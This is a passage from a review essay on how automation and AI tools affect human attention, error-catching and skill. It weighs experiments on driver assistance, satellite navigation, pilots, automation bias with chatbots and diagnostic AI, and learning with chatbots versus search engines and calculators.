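It is also unclear how much the distraction affects safety. After adjusting for how much the owners used the systems, the AAA Foundation researchers found no significant difference in their rate of crashes, near misses and similar events. The borrowers had more of these events with the systems on, possibly because they were testing what the car could do.

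The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies, concludes, like the Volvo study, that drivers pay less attention under partial automation than when driving by hand. The evidence on mental workload is mixed. Few studies follow drivers for long, and the review calls for more that do.

### Letting the driver steer too

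Some partial automation systems stop steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel. Others let the driver adjust the car's position in the lane and keep steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 people who regularly use partial automation. Ford and Nissan owners had systems that share the steering with the driver, while General Motors and Tesla owners had systems that don't.

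The owners watched videos in which their car came up behind a pickup truck towing a trailer. In one, the truck drove steadily but close to the lane line, and in another it weaved in and out of its lane. Those with shared steering were 40 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing the steady truck, and 48 per cent less likely with the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer away from it.

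Most owners thought their system shared the steering, whether or not it did. So if the design caused the difference, it probably did so through habit, because people whose system keeps switching off when they steer may learn not to steer. Both groups included one make that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't, which rules out that feature as the explanation. But Ford and Tesla attract different buyers, and people don't always do what they say they would. An experiment that randomly assigned drivers to one system or the other would be much more convincing.

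### Two simulator studies that seem to disagree

All of this concerns what drivers do while the aid is on. To find out whether they get worse at driving without it, researchers have to take it away. Miller (2018) did this with 48 people in a simulator for a University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*.

Thirty participants drove by hand for about 40 minutes, then with a lane-keeping system for 80 minutes, then by hand again for 40. The other 18 drove by hand throughout, which showed how much people changed just from getting used to the simulator. The drives took place on three days within a week. In most drives, participants also did distracting tasks on a screen, such as choosing a song or dialling a number.

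Once the aid was gone, drivers who had used it wandered more within their lane than they had before trying it. They also came closer to collisions than drivers who had always driven by hand. Performance fell most among drivers who said they trusted the system most.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), which also tested 48 drivers, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Each driver completed four sessions in the agency's simulator, with an unexpected emergency in the first and another in the last. One group had lane-keeping assistance, which shook the seat when the car neared the edge of the lane and steered it back if it crossed the line. Another had a form of adaptive cruise control, a third had both, and a fourth had neither. The study found no sign that getting used to the aids had impaired emergency responses. Drivers with cruise control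 spent more time looking at the road ahead, possibly because they checked their speed less.

| | Miller | Federal Highway Administration |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Before and after using the aid | First and last session with the aid |
| Did researchers take the aid away? | Yes | No |
| What they measured | Steering, time to collision, mental workload | Emergency response, steering, speed, where drivers looked |
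| Distracting tasks | Yes | Not part of the design |
| Result | Worse lane keeping without the aid | No impaired response to emergencies |

The results are compatible. Miller removed the aid and then measured the skill it had taken over. In the other study, the emergencies included a deer crossing the road, which calls for quick braking, and lane-keeping assistance doesn't reduce a driver's practice at braking. The drivers in that study also kept their aids to the end, so it doesn't show how they would have managed without them.

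The reassuring result on emergencies is also weak. USDOT's *Simulator Study Found That Drivers Directed More Attention to the Road Ahead* (2022) reports crash rates that correspond to 12 drivers in each group. With lane-keeping assistance alone, 9 drivers crashed in the first emergency and 11 in the last. With no aid, 11 crashed in the first and 9 in the last. None of the changes was statistically significant. Most drivers crashed with or without the aid, which left little room for it to make them worse. The average speed at impact was about 39 mph in both sessions.

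Miller's drivers may have picked up a habit rather than lost skill, since people who have driven for years are unlikely to forget how to steer in 80 minutes. The Federal Highway Administration report describes how such a habit could form. A driver who lets the car drift normally sees the result and takes more care, but if the aid corrects the drift for her, she has no reason to change. People might instead do badly with a new aid because they misunderstand it, but that should matter less with experience, and it is hard to see why it would matter after the aid had gone. Miller's drivers had only 40 minutes without the aid at the end, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

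### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation takes over route-finding but not driving. People have used it for years on most of their unfamiliar journeys, so their navigation skills have had more time to fade than any simulator study could allow.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. In one task, drivers learned which paths to take from the centre of a maze surrounded by landmarks. The researchers then hid the landmarks to see who had been relying on them. Drivers with more lifetime experience of satellite navigation relied less on landmarks and formed poorer mental maps. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more steeply.

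People who get lost easily have more reason to use satellite navigation, which would produce the same pattern in the first round of tests. Dahmani and Bohbot replied that the heavy users didn't report a worse sense of direction to begin with. The decline over three years is harder to explain this way, but it was measured in only 13 people, and nobody assigned them to use navigation more or less.

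Experiments can establish the direction of causation, though only over short periods. Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk through a city with a satellite navigation device, with a paper map, or after being shown the route. Those with the device walked further and stopped more often than the others, and drew worse maps than those who had been shown the route. Learning less about one neighbourhood doesn't mean that their ability to navigate had declined. A 2024 meta-analysis by Miola and colleagues found that people who use satellite navigation more tend to know their surroundings less well and have a poorer sense of direction, but it relied heavily on correlations.

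The effect may depend on how the device helps. Clemenson and colleagues (2021) replaced turn-by-turn directions with a sound that seemed to come from the destination, so people had to work out the route themselves. People who used the sound formed better mental maps than people who followed directions. As with shared steering, a device may be able to help people without taking over the part of the task they learn from.

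### Airline pilots

Airline pilots come closest to the plant operators Bainbridge had in mind, since they are experts who spend most of their working lives supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Some flights were routine and others involved problems such as failed instruments.

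The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. Without the map display, some lost track of where they were. Others didn't know which navigation step came next, or failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

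Watching an automated flight may help maintain a pilot's thinking skills, but only if she follows what the aircraft is doing. The study didn't test the same pilots before they had used automation, so it can't measure how much skill anyone lost. Daydreaming may also simply be more common among weaker pilots.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a manual approach to a runway in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. These results are less reassuring about hand-flying than those of Casner and colleagues, but they don't necessarily contradict them, because a pilot can become less precise and still fly well enough to land safely.

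When Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, the pilots' hand flying and their awareness of what the aircraft was doing both failed. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots at the controls had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

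Regulators now advise airlines to keep pilots in practice at flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert urging airlines to let pilots do so when conditions are suitable, and European regulators published similar advice the same year. The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management recommends that airlines have a policy on manual flying and train pilots for it, and also covers how to monitor the aircraft. American airlines must have pilots practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including departures and arrivals.

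The findings of Casner and colleagues suggest that a pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the map display and the computer's steering cues practises the skill that held up best. To practise the skills that had faded, she would have to work out her position and plan the next step herself, which is safer in a simulator than on a busy approach.

### The five questions on the road and in the air

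Anyone who is looking can see a car drift out of its lane, unlike a flaw in a weld, which can be hidden. But partial automation gives the driver less reason to look, and she may see no warning before the system meets something it can't handle. Satellite navigation failures can be harder to notice, because a driver who takes a needlessly long route may never find out.

Some safeguards don't depend on the driver's skill. Emergency braking, for example, reacts to an imminent crash whether or not the driver has noticed it. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can check attention more directly than a sensor in the steering wheel. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, but most drivers never take another test after getting their licence.

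A driver's failure shows at once, unlike a bad weld, which can hold for years. This immediate feedback makes driving easier to learn, but the driver has no time to ask for a second opinion. Most lapses of attention have no consequences, though, so somebody who looks at her phone for three seconds and finds the car still in its lane wrongly learns that looking away was safe.

The biggest difference between driving and the vibe-coded app is training. A licensed driver has passed a test, so she has a skill to lose and can recognise bad driving. She probably hasn't been trained to supervise a car, and the Department for Transport review found that drivers often overestimate what these systems can do. Navigation requires no licence, so a teenager who has always followed a phone's directions may never learn to navigate without them.

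Drivers still do the whole task with backstop aids, but they do very little of it while partial automation is on. Cicchino cites a trial in which Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8 to 20 per cent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. They drove the rest by hand, which probably protects their skills for now. If they start using it on most journeys, they will need another way to practise, as long-haul pilots already do.

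## Experiments on whether people catch the tool's errors

A driver who lets her car drift while using partial automation might also have let it drift without the system. To find out how much the tool contributes to such mistakes, researchers have to give some people the tool and others the same task without it, and compare what each group misses.

### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment of this kind in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

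Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka gives the results in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3 per cent. Since students without the aid caught nearly all of these events, difficulty in noticing them does not explain the 41 per cent miss rate.

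Students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, or 65 per cent, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. They often failed to check the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the events where the aid failed. This is an improvement if all events matter equally, but not if the aid tends to fail in serious emergencies such as an aircraft fire.

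Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire to look for. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. It is therefore risky to rely on people's own accounts of whether they check a tool.

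### Mammograms and a consulting case

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Each came with a rating on the standard scale of how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

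| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The groups were small, so the differences between them are imprecise. The study had no readings without AI, so, unlike Skitka's experiment, it can't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

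*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), whose results were first released in 2023, describes a trial that compared management consultants working with and without GPT-4. Some of the 758 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands it should invest in. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer also depended on details in interview notes. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got it right, 19 percentage points more than those with AI. Brief training in how to use the model did not help. Graders nevertheless gave the AI users higher average marks for the quality of their written recommendations.

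This is close to the problem of finished-looking output with a hidden defect, but it is a single case, chosen so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. On tasks that GPT-4 could do, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. Newer models would probably solve the case, so the trial gives little evidence of how often consultants now meet a task like it.

### What happens when the tool gets better

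If tools keep improving, the most relevant experiments are those that vary how good the tool is. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts with a model of a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good. An AI gives her a score, s, between 0 and 1. She can go by the score or pay a cost to study the CV, which in the model always gives her the right answer. If half of all candidates are good, then

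probability that the candidate is good = s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

where a is the AI's precision. She studies the CV only if this probability leaves enough doubt to justify the cost. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so she studies fewer CVs and catches fewer of its remaining mistakes.

Suppose that studying a CV costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. She then studies it whenever the probability is between 10 and 90 per cent. Working through the model for four AIs gives these results:

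| AI's accuracy if she always followed it | CVs she studies | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

Mistakes are most common with tools of middling quality, as in the earlier example of a tool that is good enough to discourage checking but not good enough to go unchecked. The recruiter still has good reason to check less. When she moves from the first AI to the second, she studies 31 fewer CVs per 100 and makes 0.6 more wrong decisions. A wrong decision is only as bad for her as studying ten CVs, so she is better off overall.

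Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and he analysed the other 32. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

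Those without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 per cent AI spent about 30, and those with the 85 per cent AI spent roughly the same time as those with none. So it would be more accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder than that the better one made them slack off. (They didn't open significantly more sections of each CV, so they may have spent the extra time thinking.)

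The effect on their decisions is much less clear. Recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was of borderline statistical significance only on a 10-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, where the weaker AI led by about 7.4 to 7.2.

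Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They said that the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording may have changed how carefully people worked. If so, a company could keep the better AI and describe it less favorably.

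A bigger problem with the lesson that firms might want a worse AI is that the model assumes a recruiter who studies a CV always gets it right, whereas the real recruiters were less accurate alone than either AI. Those with the 85 per cent accurate AI could have matched its accuracy by always following it, but they were right only 74 per cent of the time. They agreed with it on about 74 per cent of applications. Together these figures imply that, per 100 applications, they corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overruled about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations, so they intervened often and usually made the result worse.

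This estimate is rough. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were wrong more than a quarter of the time on their own. But recruiters did about 11 points worse than if they had simply followed the better AI, and that figure doesn't depend on this estimate.

Experienced recruiters seemed to gain more than inexperienced ones from the weaker AI, and less from the almost perfect one, because they were more inclined to use their own judgment. This helps when the tool is often wrong. But once the tool is more accurate than the expert, an expert who still relies on her own judgment will do worse than a novice who follows the tool.

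### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

The recruiters saw a recommendation whether they wanted one or not, but people usually choose when to ask a chatbot. Participants had that choice in three experiments that Shaw and Nave (2026) report in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

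In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle, with a short explanation either way. People with access to the chat opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

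People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Access therefore raised the share solved by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong.

The 79.8 per cent figure sounds more alarming than the 14-point loss, but it overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people find tempting anyway, so many who accepted them would probably have made the same mistake without help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a stricter measure, which is how often people give up a correct first judgment after seeing wrong advice. Shaw and Nave didn't collect first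 answers, so nobody can calculate this rate from their data.

They call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and argue that it goes further than automation bias because the person stops reasoning. But the experiments mainly recorded people's answers, not how they reached them, so "automation bias" describes the results well enough. Somebody who worked on the puzzle, got confused and settled for the chatbot's answer would look the same as somebody who never tried.

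The effect on confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have less reason to ask for a second opinion. People using the chatbot reported average confidence of 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A separate experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that advice can have this effect even when it is wrong and people are paid to be accurate.

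Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Both findings are correlations. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. They had chosen to rely on it, so they may have differed from the other participants to begin with.

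### Doctors given flawed advice

Doctors know much more about diagnosis than most people know about trick puzzles, so they should be better at spotting bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested whether doctors catch such errors. The 44 doctors, in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

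Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the drop in correct diagnoses on the other three must have been about twice as large, or 29 points.

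The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

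In both the puzzles and the Pakistani trial, researchers deliberately made about half of the advice wrong. A current model makes far fewer mistakes on cases like these. That reduces the total harm, but it could also make each mistake harder to catch, because doctors who rarely find an error may stop looking for one, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The researchers also chose the errors themselves, and these may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes on its own.

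### Does polish make errors harder to catch?

The argument that generative AI differs from earlier tools depends heavily on the idea that polished output makes errors harder to notice. To test this, researchers have to vary how polished the output is while keeping the errors the same.

Few experiments have tested whether a tool's confident language makes people less likely to catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent and assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Shaw and Nave's chatbot presented all its wrong answers confidently, so their results can't show whether confidence made a difference.

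Experiments outside clinical practice have tested the effects of stated confidence. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of what looked like an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people were more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though the answers were no more accurate.

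These results support the idea that people judge an answer partly by how it is presented. But a phrase at the start of an answer is very different from the polish of a whole contract or app. Researchers could test the effect of polish directly by giving lawyers and non-lawyers a contract with a missing clause, in a rough version and a polished one. If the argument is right, both groups should overlook the omission more often in the polished version, and the difference between versions should be larger for the non-lawyers.

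Polish could also help people catch errors, because a reader who doesn't have to struggle with bad grammar and inconsistent numbering has more attention left for what the contract says. Until somebody runs such experiments on finished work, the claim that polish itself makes people miss errors will remain plausible but little tested.

### Warnings, rewards and deciding first

General warnings are not enough to make people catch a tool's errors. Skitka's students knew that the aid could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI. Warnings may still help a little. The experiments can't rule this out, because neither included an unwarned group for comparison.

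A warning about a particular case seems more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate its recommendation was likely to be. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

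The traffic light combined the ratings of three other language models. The doctors effectively had a second tool checking the first, so they may have caught more errors without getting better at checking. A second check is still useful, as in the earlier case where one model found the security hole another had left. But it won't help when the models share a mistake, and the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were misled most often when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

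Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, tested rewards and feedback together. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other group rejected 20.0 per cent. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

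| Puzzles solved | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

However, people with rewards and feedback also did much better without the chatbot. They did about 19 points worse with a wrong answer from the chatbot than with no chatbot, while the other group did 12 points worse. The difference could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, there is no sign that rewards and feedback made wrong advice less harmful relative to what people could do alone. Also, few people in ordinary work learn within seconds whether an answer was right.

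Explaining an AI's answers has mixed effects on over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes. Finding the way out of a complicated maze takes a long time, but it is quick to check whether a path someone has drawn goes through a wall. An explanation of a diagnosis is seldom as easy to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

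Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. That is a serious obstacle for a company whose customers can switch to a chatbot that answers at once. Deciding first also works only if the user can produce an answer of her own. Tastemaker's author could not have written a secure connector first and compared it with Claude's.

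### When following the tool was the better policy

Countermeasures that make people more sceptical are useful only if scepticism improves the result. For three of the experiments it is possible to compare people working alone, people with the tool, and what they would have scored by always doing what the tool said:

| Experiment | People alone | People with the tool | Always following the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
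| Skitka's students | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Recruiters, 75% AI | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Recruiters, 85% AI | 72% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiters, almost perfect AI | 72% | 85% | over 99% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 46% | about 51% | about 50% |

In every row, people did better with the tool than without it, although for the recruiters with the 85 per cent AI the gain was too small to rule out chance. But people never beat the tool by much more than a point, and the recruiters with the two better AIs did much worse than the tool. Judged on average accuracy alone, always following the tool would have been about as good as what people did, or much better.

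Doctors have also failed to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own.

People still have reason to check a tool when they have something reliable to check it against. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so they could have caught every one of the aid's errors by watching the gauges. Anyone who solved Shaw and Nave's puzzles carefully could also have known when the chatbot was wrong. The recruiters had only their own impressions of the CVs, which were usually less accurate than the AI's predictions, so they could not have reliably known which of its recommendations to reject, however hard they tried.

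## Experiments that take the tool away

The recruiters and the puzzle solvers could use the tool during their tasks, so their results show how well they used it. Researchers have to take the tool away to find out what it does to people's own ability. Usually one group practises a task with the tool while another practises without it, and then both take the same test unaided.

### Why people might score lower

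Suppose a pupil can solve 55 per cent of a set of fraction problems. She practises with a chatbot, and afterwards she solves 90 per cent of similar problems with it and 60 per cent without it. Another pupil, who started at the same level and practised by hand, now solves 65 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

The fall from 90 to 60 shows only how much the chatbot was helping. Trattner calls this the "tool-removal cost" in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) and warns that it doesn't measure skill loss. To see how the chatbot affected her learning, we have to compare her 60 per cent with the other pupil's 65. She learned less than she would have by hand, but she hasn't lost any skill, because she is still better than when she started.

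She may also have been able to solve 65 per cent but lacked the motivation to work through the problems after getting instant answers. Researchers can look for this by counting how many problems people skip, and can make it less likely by paying for correct answers. To detect skill loss, they have to test people before the practice as well as after it. Many experiments only account for motivation, only test people beforehand, or do neither.

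### Chatbots against search engines

Most of these experiments compare using a chatbot with using no tool. To test directly whether generative AI differs from earlier technology, researchers have to compare it with an older tool.

In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Shiri Melumad describes seven experiments she ran with Jin Ho Yun. People spent as long as they liked learning about a topic with either a chatbot or a Google search, then wrote advice about it for somebody else. The chatbot users felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 independent readers, who didn't know which tool the writers had used, found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and trusted it less.

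Melumad and Yun think this happens because a chatbot gives people a summary, while a web search makes them find sources and put the information together themselves. According to the abstract, quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), chatbot users risk ending up with shallower knowledge even when both tools give them the same core facts. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another comparison with similar results. Chatbot users reported less mental effort, and search engine users seemed to explore the subject in more depth.

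These experiments, with 10,462 participants, are the best direct evidence that generative AI affects learning differently from an older tool. But the quality of the advice participants wrote depends on effort as well as knowledge. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay didn't depend on how good their advice was, so some chatbot users may have known more than they wrote down. The experiments also measured what people learned about one topic, so they don't show that anyone became worse at finding things out.

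The chatbot users felt they had learned less, which is somewhat reassuring because someone who knows her grasp of a subject is shallow can at least decide to read more. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers, by contrast, became more confident when they had a chatbot, even though half of its answers were wrong.

### Essays written with electrodes on

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of 18 people, who wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tool. The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT* reports that they were mostly college students, that the chatbot was GPT-4o and that the search engine gave no AI answers. Each person wrote three 20-minute essays over four months while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

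The researchers measured connectivity, or how closely activity at one electrode was linked to activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in people with no tool, weaker in those with the search engine and weakest in those with the chatbot. The chatbot users also felt the least ownership of their essays. Margondai and colleagues report that, in the first session, 83 per cent of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

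Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used a chatbot wrote without it and those who had worked unaided used one. The former chatbot users showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as "under-engagement". They called the general problem "cognitive debt".

In a comment on the study's preprint, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the study needed about 159 participants instead of 54. The study also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how it allowed for chance findings. The preprint contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. And weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or a shift in attention rather than less thinking.

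Even if the recordings were flawless, the fourth session couldn't show whether the former chatbot users had got worse at writing unaided or had just had less practice. They were writing their first unaided essay of the study, while the no-tool group had already written three, and nobody had measured how the chatbot users wrote unaided beforehand. Someone who can't quote an essay that a chatbot largely wrote hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. Each person had also spent only about an hour writing with the chatbot over the four months.

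People who used the search engine quoted their essays about as well as people with no tool, and only the chatbot users did worse. Stanković and colleagues count this against the idea that relying on any tool builds up a cognitive debt. The result is also consistent with chatbots having an effect that search engines don't, but groups of 18 are too small to settle whether they do.

### What happened with calculators

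Schools had a similar argument about pocket calculators in the 1970s, and researchers have since studied that question far more thoroughly than the one about chatbots. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, including the two meta-analyses mentioned earlier, by Hembree and Dessart and by Ellington.

In the most relevant studies, pupils used calculators in lessons and then took tests without them. These pupils gained little from the calculators, but they did no worse than pupils who had never used them. Pupils who could also use calculators in the test did better, and the gains were largest when teachers had designed the lessons around the calculator. Pupils also liked mathematics more. Hembree and Dessart found one exception, in the fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

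These findings contradict the claim that tools always erode the mental skills they replace. Calculators do exactly the work that pencil-and-paper arithmetic tests measure, yet pupils who used them generally kept that ability. So anyone who thinks chatbots erode skill needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to calculators.

Like Margondai and colleagues, Voinea and colleagues note that a chatbot can do the thinking that a calculator leaves to the pupil. They add that a chatbot's answer looks complete and is harder to check than a sum. These are good reasons to expect a difference between chatbots and calculators, but they don't show that there is one.

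The calculator users were also learning arithmetic in class, whereas in most of the chatbot experiments the tool replaced the practice. A school that added chatbots to its lessons and kept the practice might get results more like those for calculators. But classroom studies don't cover adults who learned long division at school and have used a calculator ever since.

### Pupils with a chatbot and with a tutor

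In the best-known school experiment (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with neither, and then took an exam without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) summarises this experiment along with many others.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice scores | Exam scores |
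|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

(The percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI had averaged 50 marks in the exam, those who had used the chatbot would have averaged about 41.)

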